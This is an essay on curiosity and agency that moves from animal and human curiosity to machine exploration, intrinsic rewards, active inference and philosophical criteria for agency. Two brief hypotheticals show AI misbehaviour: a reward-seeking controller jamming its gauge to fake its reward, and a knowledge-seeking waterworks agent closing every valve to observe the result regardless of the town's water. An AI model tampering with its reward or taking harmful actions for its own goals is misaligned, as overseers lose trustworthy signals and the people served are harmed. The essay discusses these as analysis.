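In an experiment also published in 1966, Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges tested zoo animals of more than 200 species. They put wooden blocks, steel chains, dowels, rubber tubing and crumpled paper into the cages, roughly scaled to the size of the animal, and watched in six-minute sessions. Primates responded most, followed closely by carnivores. Reptiles mostly did little, though an Orinoco crocodile lunged at every object and bit it. Individuals also varied from day to day. One porcupine ignored everything in its first session, then chewed all of it in the second while dancing on its hind legs. The differences between species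 are hard to interpret, because the objects may have suited animals that grasp and chase things. Some animals may also have been checking whether the objects were food.

Michael Kuba and colleagues dealt with that last problem in a later study of octopuses. They offered shellfish and plastic toys of similar size, both when the animals were hungry and when they had eaten. The octopuses were more likely to explore the shellfish when they were hungry, but hunger did not affect how often they explored the toys. This is good evidence that they were not mistaking the toys for food. Monkeys provide a different kind of evidence, since they will give up some juice to learn the outcome of a gamble even when they cannot use the information.

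Research on human curiosity has concentrated on why people are curious about one thing and not another. George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity arises from a gap between what people know and what they wish to know. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* points out that this assumes a wish to know, so it can't explain where the wish comes from. Psychologists often compare the gap to an itch, but Scientific American's *No Spoilers, Please! Why Curiosity Makes Us Patient* notes that most people watching a murder mystery don't reach for their phones to look up the killer. Haziza's analysis of phrases such as "curious to see" helps explain why. Someone who is curious to see how the film ends wants to find out by watching it, and looking it up would spoil that.

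Curiosity cannot depend only on the size of the gap, either. Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the example of random static on a television, which is always new and unpredictable but boring because there is nothing to learn from it. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to learn. On this view, curiosity depends on whether a person is making progress in learning. Findings about infants fit this fairly well, since infants prefer to look at new things of intermediate complexity, which keep them learning for longer. Jennifer Nagel describes curiosity as an appetite for surprise. Surprises correct an animal's expectations, so an animal that seeks them is in effect seeking knowledge, even if it cannot think about knowledge.

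### Velleman's argument

Velleman starts from motives that people disown. Suppose a man who is trying to give up heroin sets off to see his dealer. His desire for the drug and his belief that the dealer has some cause him to go, but he hates the craving and feels carried along by it. Velleman concludes that a desire and a belief can cause what someone does without the person fully taking part.

Frankfurt would say that the man does not want to be moved by his craving. Velleman thinks this further desire cannot solve the problem, because the man could disown it too, and could even feel alienated from his own values. He also does not want to treat the agent as an extra cause beyond the events in his mind. He therefore looks for a motive that plays the agent's role of reviewing other motives and supporting one of them, and that the agent cannot disown. He proposes the desire to act in accordance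 with reasons. A man who asked whether to be moved by that desire would already be looking for a reason, and so would still be moved by it.

The link with curiosity comes from Velleman's view of reasons. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) says that a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense, meaning that the agent could explain it. Having plenty of shoes is a reason against shopping for more, because it makes the shopping harder to understand. "Because I'm happy" is a reason for whistling, although the whistling is not a means to anything. On this view, wanting to act in accordance with reasons is wanting to understand what one is doing, and people mostly achieve this by not acting until they know what they are going to do.

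This wish resembles curiosity as Haziza defines it. It concerns a question, only knowledge satisfies it, and it does not seem to be a means to anything else. But you can come to know what you will do this afternoon by deciding and then doing it, whereas to find out whether it will rain you have to look for evidence. The wish can also discourage novelty. A rat that has just explored the left arm of a maze tends to try the right arm next, but a person who wants to make sense to himself has some reason to do what he usually does. One of Velleman's examples is someone who explains why he has already arrived by saying that he is punctual. So even if the argument succeeds, it makes a wish for self-understanding part of agency, and a person could have that wish with little interest in finding out anything else.

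According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele objects that desires, unlike agents, do not deliberate, decide or act, so talk of a desire playing the agent's role is at best a metaphor. He also thinks the addict does take part in going to his dealer, but in a defective way. If so, the case does not show that Davidson's theory leaves out the agent.

Velleman can reply that he calls this desire the agent only "functionally speaking", meaning that the behaviour it guides is the person's own doing. A pump can do the work of a heart during an operation without being a heart. But the comparison helps only if the desire can do the agent's work. It might reinforce one motive over another, but it is harder to see how it could compare the motives. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for an agent among the workings of the mind and focuses instead on the agent's place in the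 world.

Velleman has less to say against Mele's point about the addict. He says he studies the clearest cases of action because they raise the hardest problems, and he accepts that people can act on a motive without acting for a reason. This concedes much of Mele's point. It also limits the argument about disowning, which shows at most that someone who reflects on their motives must care about reasons. The argument doesn't apply to a dog that chases a cat without ever reflecting on its motives.

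Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, objects that Velleman's account seems inconsistent with genuine self-determination, but also gives inquiry an important role. For Ally, people's inquisitiveness about their own experiences makes practical reason and will possible. This too is a claim about distinctively human agency.

### The incurious clerk

Suppose a clerk renews parking permits. She stamps each form if the address is inside the zone and sends it back if it isn't. When the printer jams, she clears it, because the permits have to go out by four o'clock. She never wonders who the drivers are or why the zone ends at the canal. If she has to look up a registration number, she wants it only so that she can finish the form.

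The clerk acts intentionally. She has aims and beliefs, makes plans, and changes what she does when something goes wrong. Intentional action therefore does not require curiosity, and neither does minimal agency, which requires even less.

Velleman could say that the clerk does want to understand one thing, her own behaviour. She knows that she is renewing permits because it is her job, so the wish is always satisfied and nobody notices it. This reply is reasonable, and it fits the starting point of Liquin and Lombrozo's *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*, that only some observations prompt people to ask "why?" But suppose she notices that she has been stamping forms from the rejected pile. If she stops because her behaviour makes no sense to her, she has the wish that Velleman describes. We can just as easily imagine that she stops only because the wrong drivers would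 get permits. In that case, Velleman would deny that she is an autonomous agent, but she still seems to stamp and sort the forms for reasons.

The second clerk may lack the reflective agency of persons. If she never asks whether her reasons are good, she cannot govern herself by the answer. But even reflective agency may not require curiosity in the strict sense. A nurse might examine her motives only because she fears harming a patient, in which case she wants the answer only as a means of avoiding harm. Velleman's account requires the wish for self-understanding to be more basic than that, because a person could review and reject a wish that merely served some other aim.

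Becoming a competent agent might still require curiosity. In a 1988 study by Michael Renner, which Jennifer Nagel describes, some rats grew up in bare cages and others in cages with wooden toys, pieces of tunnel and metal enclosures. Renner put them in an arena and chased them with a noisy remote-controlled car. The way out was hidden under a box that they could enter only from the top. All the rats explored the arena, but only those that had grown up with objects to investigate escaped within the three-minute limit.

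This suggests that earlier exploration helps an animal to act well later. It doesn't show that the exploration has to come from curiosity, because the two groups had different opportunities to explore but may have wanted to explore equally. Jennifer Nagel accepts that an animal looking only for food would also learn whenever something surprised it, but thinks curiosity makes the learning faster. The clerk could have learned her job without curiosity if someone had taught her every step.

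## Where does exploration in machines come from?

A machine can seek information without being curious about it, as a clerk does when looking up a registration number only to finish a form. A system that is good at collecting reward will often look for facts that help it collect more. Designers can also make a machine explore by having it choose some actions at random or by giving it an extra reward for finding things out. Only the extra reward resembles curiosity, and how closely depends on what the designers measure.

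### Exploring to reach a goal

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

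Suppose a person must choose one of several acts and can first run an experiment at no cost. Good's proof compares choosing without the result and choosing with it:

1. Without the experiment, she has to settle on a single act. She works out how well each act would do under each possible result, weights these values by the probability of the result, adds them up, and takes the act with the highest total.
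2. With the experiment, she can take the best act for each result separately. Her expected utility is the sum of those best values, weighted in the same way.
3. She could still take the same act whatever the result, so the experiment cannot lower her total. It raises the total unless one act is best under every result.

In symbols, Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k), where f(j,k) is the probability of result k times the expected utility of act j given that result.

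A machine usually has to give up some reward to get information, but the same reasoning shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a machine can pull either of two levers and its only goal is to collect reward. The known lever gives 0.55 on every pull. The unknown lever either always gives 0.9 or always gives 0.1, with equal odds.

| Pulls left | Use the known lever throughout | Try the unknown lever, then use the better one |
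|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.225 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 7.025 |

With two pulls left, the first pull of the unknown lever yields 0.50 on average, which is 0.05 less than the known lever. If it yields 0.9, the machine pulls it again. If it yields 0.1, the machine goes back to the known lever and gets 0.55. The second pull therefore yields 0.725 on average, which is 0.175 more than the known lever, and every later pull has the same advantage. Trying the unknown lever is worthwhile whenever at least one more pull will follow.

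This calculation does not include a desire for knowledge. If the unknown lever's reward were either 0.5 or 0.1, finding out which would be worthless, because the machine would use the known lever in both cases.

The theorem depends on some assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The experiment must not change the thing that matters. In an Abbott and Costello film, for example, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The person experimenting must also expect to learn correctly from the result and then choose the best act. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can also fail in games, where a player's actions can change the probabilities that matter to that player. For example, insurers may no longer want to cover a woman who takes a free genetic test, because they know that she now knows her risk.

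Engineers call a policy Bayes-optimal if it takes full account of what it could learn. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such a policy chooses actions both for their immediate reward and for information that can lead to more reward later. The calculation is easy for two levers but far too slow for most real problems, so engineers approximate it or hope that training will produce a similar policy.

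Exploration sometimes comes from training. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose among three levers, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. The levers stayed the same for several rounds and then changed without warning. Nothing in the training rewarded exploration. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the levers scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the levers lasted 30 rounds on average. When they lasted one round on average, so information was rarely useful later, it scored 0.04. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 brought the score down to −0.05, no better than chance.

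Rentschler and Roberts had also expected that the training would need to count rewards from later rounds. In the lever task, the model explored just as well when its training counted only the current round, but in a maze-like task the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. They suggest that the model's estimates for each lever varied from one context to the next in a way that imitated random sampling. If so, some of this exploration came from something like chance. The training data also came from levers pulled at random. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn to explore for the sake of reward, but not that the whole process can work without random exploration.

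Training with reward can also lead a system not to explore. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that leading methods of this kind got stuck when exploring meant giving up reward in the early rounds. This is probably because exploring only lowers reward until the system learns to use the information it gathers, so training discourages exploration before it can help. To fix this, Norman trained one policy only to explore and another only to exploit what the first had found.

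Even a perfect reasoner can stop exploring too early. Suppose the machine has ten pulls left but thinks there is only one chance in ten that the unknown lever is the good kind. Trying it is then worth 5.445, slightly less than the 5.5 from the known lever, so the machine keeps pulling the known lever. Doing so gives it no information about the other one, so if it started with the wrong odds, it will never find out. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on theoretical reinforcement learners, describes the same problem in AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world. In some worlds AIXI eventually stops exploring because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. With sufficiently dogmatic starting probabilities, it may never explore at all.

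### Exploring by chance

One remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which a machine usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks at random among all actions. If ε is 0.1, the pessimistic machine will pull the unknown lever on 5% of its turns, which gives it about a 40% chance of trying the lever at least once in ten pulls. This is exploration, but nothing in the machine aims at information. It keeps pulling the lever at random just as often after it has learned that the lever yields only 0.1.

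Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, makes better use of chance. The machine picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its estimated probability, acts as if it were true, and then updates the probabilities. If the unknown lever is equally likely to be good or bad, the machine pulls it half the time. Once the lever has proved bad, the machine stops pulling it. In Rentschler and Roberts's three-lever task, Thompson sampling scored 0.61 and ε-greedy 0.50. But Thompson sampling still doesn't aim to find anything out. With one pull left, it will try the unknown lever half the time, even though the information can no longer help.

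Random action works badly when rewards are rare. A machine that moves at random along a straight corridor keeps undoing its own progress, so the average time it takes to get a given distance from a closed end grows with the square of that distance. Getting 270 steps away takes about 73,000 steps on average. Until the machine reaches a reward, every action has received zero reward, so training can't favour one action over another and the machine keeps moving at random.

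Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested this in a maze of nine rooms based on the computer game *Doom*. The system could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward only for finding a vest. The shortest route to the vest took about 270 steps, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100. A standard learner that explored with ε-greedy scored 0%. The same learner scored 100% when it also received a reward for meeting things it could not yet predict. When they moved the starting point to 350 steps away, the standard learner still never succeeded, while the one with the extra reward had a perfect score in 66% of runs.

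Random action can also be dangerous. A waterworks controller that opens valves at random may burst a pipe before it learns to avoid doing so. *AIXIjs* describes a theoretical result that applies when some mistakes are irreversible and the agent does not know which. If the agent explores enough to guarantee that it eventually finds the best policy, it will also eventually make one of those mistakes.

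### Rewarding the search

Pathak and colleagues' extra reward is an intrinsic reward, computed from the system's own predictions. Researchers have proposed many such rewards, and four of them show how much the formula matters.

**Prediction error.** The system forecasts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the size of its mistake. Pathak and colleagues used

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

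Here s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a list of numbers that describes it, φ̂(s′) is the system's prediction of that list, and η is a scaling factor. A similar measure is surprisal, −log p(s′), which is large when the system assigned the next state a low probability.

**Learning progress.** In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the improvement in a system's predictions, not the error itself. A simple version is

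r = E(old model) − E(new model)

where E is the prediction error on the same observations before and after the system learns from them. In his later version, the reward is the number of bits that the system saves in storing its history, because something that it has understood takes less space to record.

**Information gain.** This reward measures how much uncertainty an observation removes. *AIXIjs* defines it as

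IG(e) = H(w) − H(w | e)

where w is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to its hypotheses, e is the observation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(w) is −Σ w log₂ w, which comes to one bit for two equally likely hypotheses and zero for a certainty.

**Empowerment.** Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 that a system should seek states from which its actions make the most difference. The formula is

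𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′)

where I(A; S′) is the number of bits that the choice of action A gives about the later state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action. If every action has a fixed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states that the system can reach. A robot on a tiled floor that can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, in the middle of the room. In a corner it can reach only three tiles and has about 1.6 bits.

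Empowerment rewards an agent more for having options than for learning about them. The robot may have to explore to discover what its actions do, but under this formula it would stay in the middle of a familiar room and ignore an unfamiliar cupboard. In the lever example, empowerment gives an agent no reason to try the unknown lever, because the same two levers will be there whichever one it pulls.

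The other three rewards favour the unknown lever. It helps to add a third lever that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the machine already knows these odds. The table shows the average intrinsic reward per pull, without the scaling factor.

| Intrinsic reward | Known lever | Unknown lever, first pull | Unknown lever, later pulls | Coin-toss lever, every pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (squared) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
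| Surprisal | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

With only the original two levers and one pull left, a machine that seeks information gain tries the unknown lever, giving up 0.05 of ordinary reward on average to learn something it will never use. A machine that explores only to get more reward takes the known lever. The last pull is therefore a good test of why a machine explores. The machine that seeks information gain is curious in the narrow sense that it tries to find something out even when the answer serves no other goal. But with ten pulls left, it would try the unknown lever once and then have no preference between the two, even if that lever had just given a reward of 0.9.

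Most designers add the two kinds of reward together, and the weight on the intrinsic part determines how much of the other reward the machine will give up to gain knowledge. On the last pull, the machine will try the unknown lever if that weight is above 0.05 per bit. *AIXIjs* describes another combination, BayesExp, which normally pursues reward but switches to a burst of exploration whenever the information it expects to gain passes a threshold.

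A trained policy can keep exploring after its intrinsic reward is switched off. Pathak and colleagues trained a system on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, using only prediction error as its reward, and then ran it on the third level without further training. It got much further than a system trained on the third level from scratch. The system computed no curiosity reward during that run, so the reward explains how it learned to explore but was not driving its behavior at the time.

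### Learning to play without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how far a system could get on intrinsic reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Their systems learned from prediction error, without access to the score. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in many games a system can do well just by staying alive.

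The best of Burda and colleagues' curiosity-trained systems scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a version that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When the researchers put curiosity-trained systems on both sides of the tennis game *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the software running the game broke down.

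The systems learned to avoid dying, although they received no penalty for it. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the player hits more of them, so looking for unpredictable patterns also produces a high score. Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next. In games where seeking novelty did not raise the score, some of their systems did worse than random play. The experiment is good evidence that a curiosity reward can produce skill, but games made to keep people interested are a favourable test.

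They also built a maze in which the only outside reward was 1 point for reaching the ninth room. A system trained on that reward alone never found the room. When prediction error was added to the reward, the system typically learned to reach the room every time.

Later in 2018 Burda, Edwards and others introduced Random Network Distillation, which rewards a system for its error in predicting the output of a second network whose random settings never change. The error is large for unfamiliar scenes and shrinks as they become familiar. With this reward added to the score, their system beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards in which earlier learners had often scored nothing. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which also used intrinsic rewards for novelty, became the first system to score above a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari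 set. In both cases the intrinsic reward supplemented the score and helped the system find rewards that random action would have missed, which is the same purpose that information serves in the lever example.

### The noisy television

The coin-toss lever in the table shows the problem with rewarding prediction error. The machine has nothing left to learn about that lever, but every pull gives a reward of 0.25, more than the unknown lever ever gives. The machine would therefore never find out what the unknown lever does. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after Schmidhuber's example of a screen full of static. Even a perfect model of the world would not solve it, because the average surprisal of a random event equals its entropy, and so the most random event available always gives the highest average reward.

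Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the system an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some systems reached the ninth room consistently after enough training.

Pathak and colleagues had already proposed a fix. Their system first learns to work out from two successive states which action it took between them. To do this, it needs to represent only the parts of the scene that its actions affect. It then predicts those parts and ignores the rest, such as leaves moving in the wind. When the researchers replaced 40% of the picture with static, their system still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

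Pathak's repair works only for noise that the system's own actions don't affect. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the system changed the television's picture by pressing a button, and the system with the repair slowed down there too.

Learning progress deals with both kinds of noise in principle, because predictions of static never improve. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a shift from what surprises a system to what it is coming to understand. But progress is hard to measure in practice, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. A system also cannot always tell in advance that it will make no progress, so it may have to watch the television for a while to find out. Information gain has similar advantages and drawbacks. It gives no reward for static once the system knows that it is static,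 but it requires probabilities over hypotheses, which are hard to maintain in a complicated world.

### The dark room

Some theories of the mind hold that living things try to minimise surprise. The best known is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which says that an organism stays alive by remaining in the states that its model of itself and the world makes probable. An organism can estimate its free energy, which is never lower than its surprise, so reducing free energy tends to keep surprise low. Surprise here is −log p(o), where o is what the organism observes. A machine rewarded for surprisal tries to increase this same quantity.

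Critics reply that the easiest way to avoid surprise is to stay in a dark, silent room. Real animals play and explore instead, as Berlyne observed.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered this objection in 2012. They said that surprise depends on the kind of creature making the predictions. A human being's model gives a high probability to being fed, warm and among other people, so an empty dark room soon becomes very surprising. A creature that evolved to live in dark rooms would stay in one. This answers the objection as stated, but only by building the creature's needs into the model. It also explains better why a hungry person leaves the room than why a well-fed one does.

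Active inference, the account of action that Friston and colleagues have built on the principle, gives a further reason to leave. An agent can reduce a mismatch between prediction and observation by changing the prediction, or by acting to change what it observes. When it considers a plan, it estimates the plan's expected free energy. One common way to write this is

G(plan) = −E[ln p(o)] − E[information gain]

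Here E is the average over the plan's possible outcomes, and p(o) is the probability of an observation under the agent's built-in expectations. The agent prefers the plan with the lowest G, so it avoids results that are improbable under those expectations and seeks information, which a familiar dark room cannot provide.

The formula can produce something like curiosity in the lever example. Suppose the agent's built-in expectations favour high payouts, so that ln p(o) rises by c for each unit of reward. On the last pull, the known lever is worth 0.55c, and the unknown one is worth 0.50c plus the information gain, which is about 0.69 in natural units. If c is below about 14, the agent tries the unknown lever, even though it has no later pulls in which to use what it learns.

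Researchers disagree about whether the information term in active inference follows from minimising surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that it does not. They derived what they consider the natural extension of free energy into the future and found that it discourages exploration. If they are right, active inference has an intrinsic reward for information because its designers put one in. The need to stay alive would not always produce such a reward either, since a species of bacterium in a perfectly steady environment could gradually lose all its means of sensing the outside world and still maintain and reproduce itself.

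### Does active inference do away with desire?

On a standard account, a person puts on a coat because she wants to be warm and believes the coat will help. On the active inference account, she predicts she will be warm, finds she is cold, and puts on the coat to make the prediction come true. The active inference account includes no separate desire or reward signal, only predictions and the drive to make observations match them.

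But a prediction, like the pump controller's stored line "pressure: 6 bar", can serve as a record or as a target. If the controller revised every prediction to fit the evidence, it would never open a valve. For the controller to act, its designer has to hold some predictions fixed, or nearly fixed, and let it change the world to match them. Such a prediction works like Anscombe's shopping list, so it is a desire in the thin sense.

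What people ordinarily predict can also differ from what they want. A student may be sure she will fail an exam and still study to pass it, and someone who buys a lottery ticket wants to win without expecting to. Defenders of active inference can reply that the predictions that drive action are usually unconscious and differ from the expectations people report. This reply is reasonable, but it requires a special class of predictions, which the theory identifies by the role in driving action that was previously assigned to desires.

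Active inference therefore keeps thin desire under a new name. The new name may still be useful because it puts wanting and believing on one scale, so a single calculation can weigh the value of a warm room against the value of finding out where the door leads. Active inference also suggests where some desires come from, since a body that has to stay near 37°C could have that expectation from birth. It explains less about thick desire, because the formula doesn't include whether being warm feels good.

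### Agents whose only goal is information

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to gain information by exploring its world as well as possible. AIXI depends on someone to supply its rewards, but Orseau's agent needs no teacher. It also doesn't have to divide its time between using what it knows and learning more, as reward-seeking agents do, because exploring is how it achieves its goal.

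In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau pointed out another difference between reward-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents. A reward-seeking agent may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. For example, a controller rewarded for a reading of 6 bar could jam the gauge at 6. But Orseau argued that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing by jamming the gauge, because it would already know what the gauge would show.

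The 2011 agent sought observations it had assigned a low probability, using surprisal or a similar measure. This works well in a world without randomness, because the agent fails to predict only what it does not yet know. In a random world, the agent might watch static on an untuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls such agents entropy-seeking and contrasts them with information-seeking agents, which try to work out which world they are in.

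Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, gave the information-seeking version. It chooses actions by the information gain that it expects from them, which *AIXIjs* shows to be equal to

Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here ν is a hypothesis about the world, w(ν) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and ξ is the agent's forecast, which averages the forecasts of all its hypotheses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a hypothesis's forecast differs from ξ. An action is therefore worth more the more the hypotheses' forecasts differ. The two hypotheses give completely different forecasts for the unknown lever, so the formula gives one bit. Both forecast a random result for the coin-toss lever, so the formula gives zero.

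Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Although it has no wish to survive, it also avoids traps it could never escape, because a trap would end its learning. A dark room with no way out would be about the worst place for it, even though its predictions there would soon be perfect.

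A knowledge-seeking agent's concern for its own future learning does not extend to anyone else. If it ran a town's waterworks, it would have good reason to close every valve at once to find out what happens to the pressure. The town's water supply would matter to it only as something else to predict.

Such an agent has a desire in the thin sense, since it chooses everything it does by how much information it expects to gain. It is also curious in the narrow sense, because it has no other goal that the information could serve. It need not feel anything when it learns, so it does not support the idea that curiosity requires desire in the thick sense. It also remains a theoretical model, since in its most general form it has to consider every computable world, which no actual computer can do.

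Even with unlimited computing power, the agent could not always settle every question. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No number of green emeralds seen before Tuesday can rule it out, and once Tuesday has passed, the agent can replace it with the same hypothesis about a later date.

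## How can one tell an agent from a system that only maps inputs to outputs?

A knowledge-seeking agent has a goal because its inventors wrote one into its definition. Most systems have no such definition, and looking inside them doesn't settle whether they are agents. A thermostat, a chess program and presumably a human brain all turn inputs into outputs according to some rule, so a system can do this and still be an agent. If agents differ from other systems, the difference must lie in what the rule achieves, how the system acquired it, or how people can best describe it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed criteria of each kind, and these often give conflicting results for the same machine.

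### The intentional stance

Dennett suggested, roughly, that something has beliefs and desires if it is useful to treat it as though it did. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance relies on what its makers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever such an agent would do.

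*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples that illustrate this. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone falls along a curve, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is only four words long and predicts a good deal.

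A system doesn't need feelings to pass this test. It doesn't even need a desire in the thin sense, because a thin desire is an internal state and the intentional stance deals only with patterns in behaviour. It doesn't need curiosity either. An observer could suppose that a system wants to find things out if that helped to predict it, but AlphaGo's moves make sense without that assumption.

It is harder to say what follows when the intentional stance works. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats its usefulness as good evidence that AI systems really are intentional agents. That seems fair if no other description predicts a system's behavior as well, but the design stance often does. For example, we can predict a pocket calculator perfectly by assuming that it adds numbers correctly, and assuming that it also wants to do so doesn't improve the prediction.

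### Dretske's learning condition

Dretske looked for a difference in how behaviour comes about. He held that an action is behaviour controlled by thought, and that thought gains this control through learning. As Butlin explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), an output counts as an action for Dretske if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has internal states of some type that are correlated with a feature of its surroundings.
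2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in such a state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, likes it, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets. Dretske therefore calls the state a belief that red pellets are there, and the pecking an action.

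A thermostat has an internal state that indicates cold and switches on the heating, but it never learned to do this. The scarlet gilia is a plant with an internal state that makes its flowers change colour at the height of summer, and it did not learn this either. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer can set up the same connection. Butlin accepts that Dretske's requirement needs more defence, but suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew.

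Dretske's three conditions require something like a belief but nothing like a desire. Butlin's counterexample, the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, has just this combination. AlexNet sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, which it learned to do through supervised learning on correctly labeled pictures. After training, some pattern of activity in the network indicates pandas and causes the output "panda", and training produced this causal link because the pattern indicates pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions.

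Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin grants that it has a function, but so does a heart, and a heart is not an agent. A follower of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is a very simple agent. This would be consistent, but it would leave hardly any difference between an agent and a machine that has learned something.

### Choosing an output for what it makes possible

Butlin's correction is about what a system learns from. AlexNet's outputs did not affect which picture came next, and its training compared each output only with the correct answer for that picture. A reinforcement learner's outputs change its situation, so it can learn to choose outputs for what they make possible later.

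Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, the method behind DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level in 2015. The learner stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, as an estimate of all the reward that will follow. After each action it computes the temporal-difference error,

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest stored value there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves Q(s, a) in the direction of the error.

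Suppose a pump controller learns in this way. When the pressure drops, it can speed up the motor, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Or it can stop the pump, which earns nothing but allows it to clear the intake for a reward of 10. All stored values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves a value by half the error.

1. On the first attempt the controller happens to stop the pump. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes.
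2. It then clears the intake. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of clearing the intake rises to 5.
3. On a later attempt it stops the pump again. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of stopping the pump rises to 2.25.

Speeding up the motor can never be worth more than 1, so from now on the controller will favour stopping the pump. The reward for clearing the intake now counts towards the value of the step before it. With more practice, the value of stopping the pump approaches 9.

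Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. This means the process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons.

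On the instrumental view, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. If engineers used supervised learning to train a controller to copy a reinforcement learner exactly, Butlin would say that only the reinforcement learner is an agent. Butlin also thinks that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after it stops learning, because its training still explains what it does.

Butlin's view has the odd consequence that even deliberate exploration is not enough for agency. Butlin says that machines that choose between levers with unknown payouts are not generally agents, because the levers stay the same whatever the machine does. But such a machine may give up reward on its first pull of an unknown lever in order to do better on later pulls. That looks like instrumental behaviour, even though the pull changes only the machine's information and not the levers.

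Butlin's account also challenges the claim that agency requires desire in the thin sense. Once the pump controller has finished learning, it looks up the action with the highest stored value. It has no separate state that represents steady pressure and sets it as a target. In this respect it is like a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit. Butlin says that the controller still has a goal, which comes from its history of reinforcement. One could reply that the stored values together amount to a target, much as the organisation of a bacterium might.

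### Agents and devices

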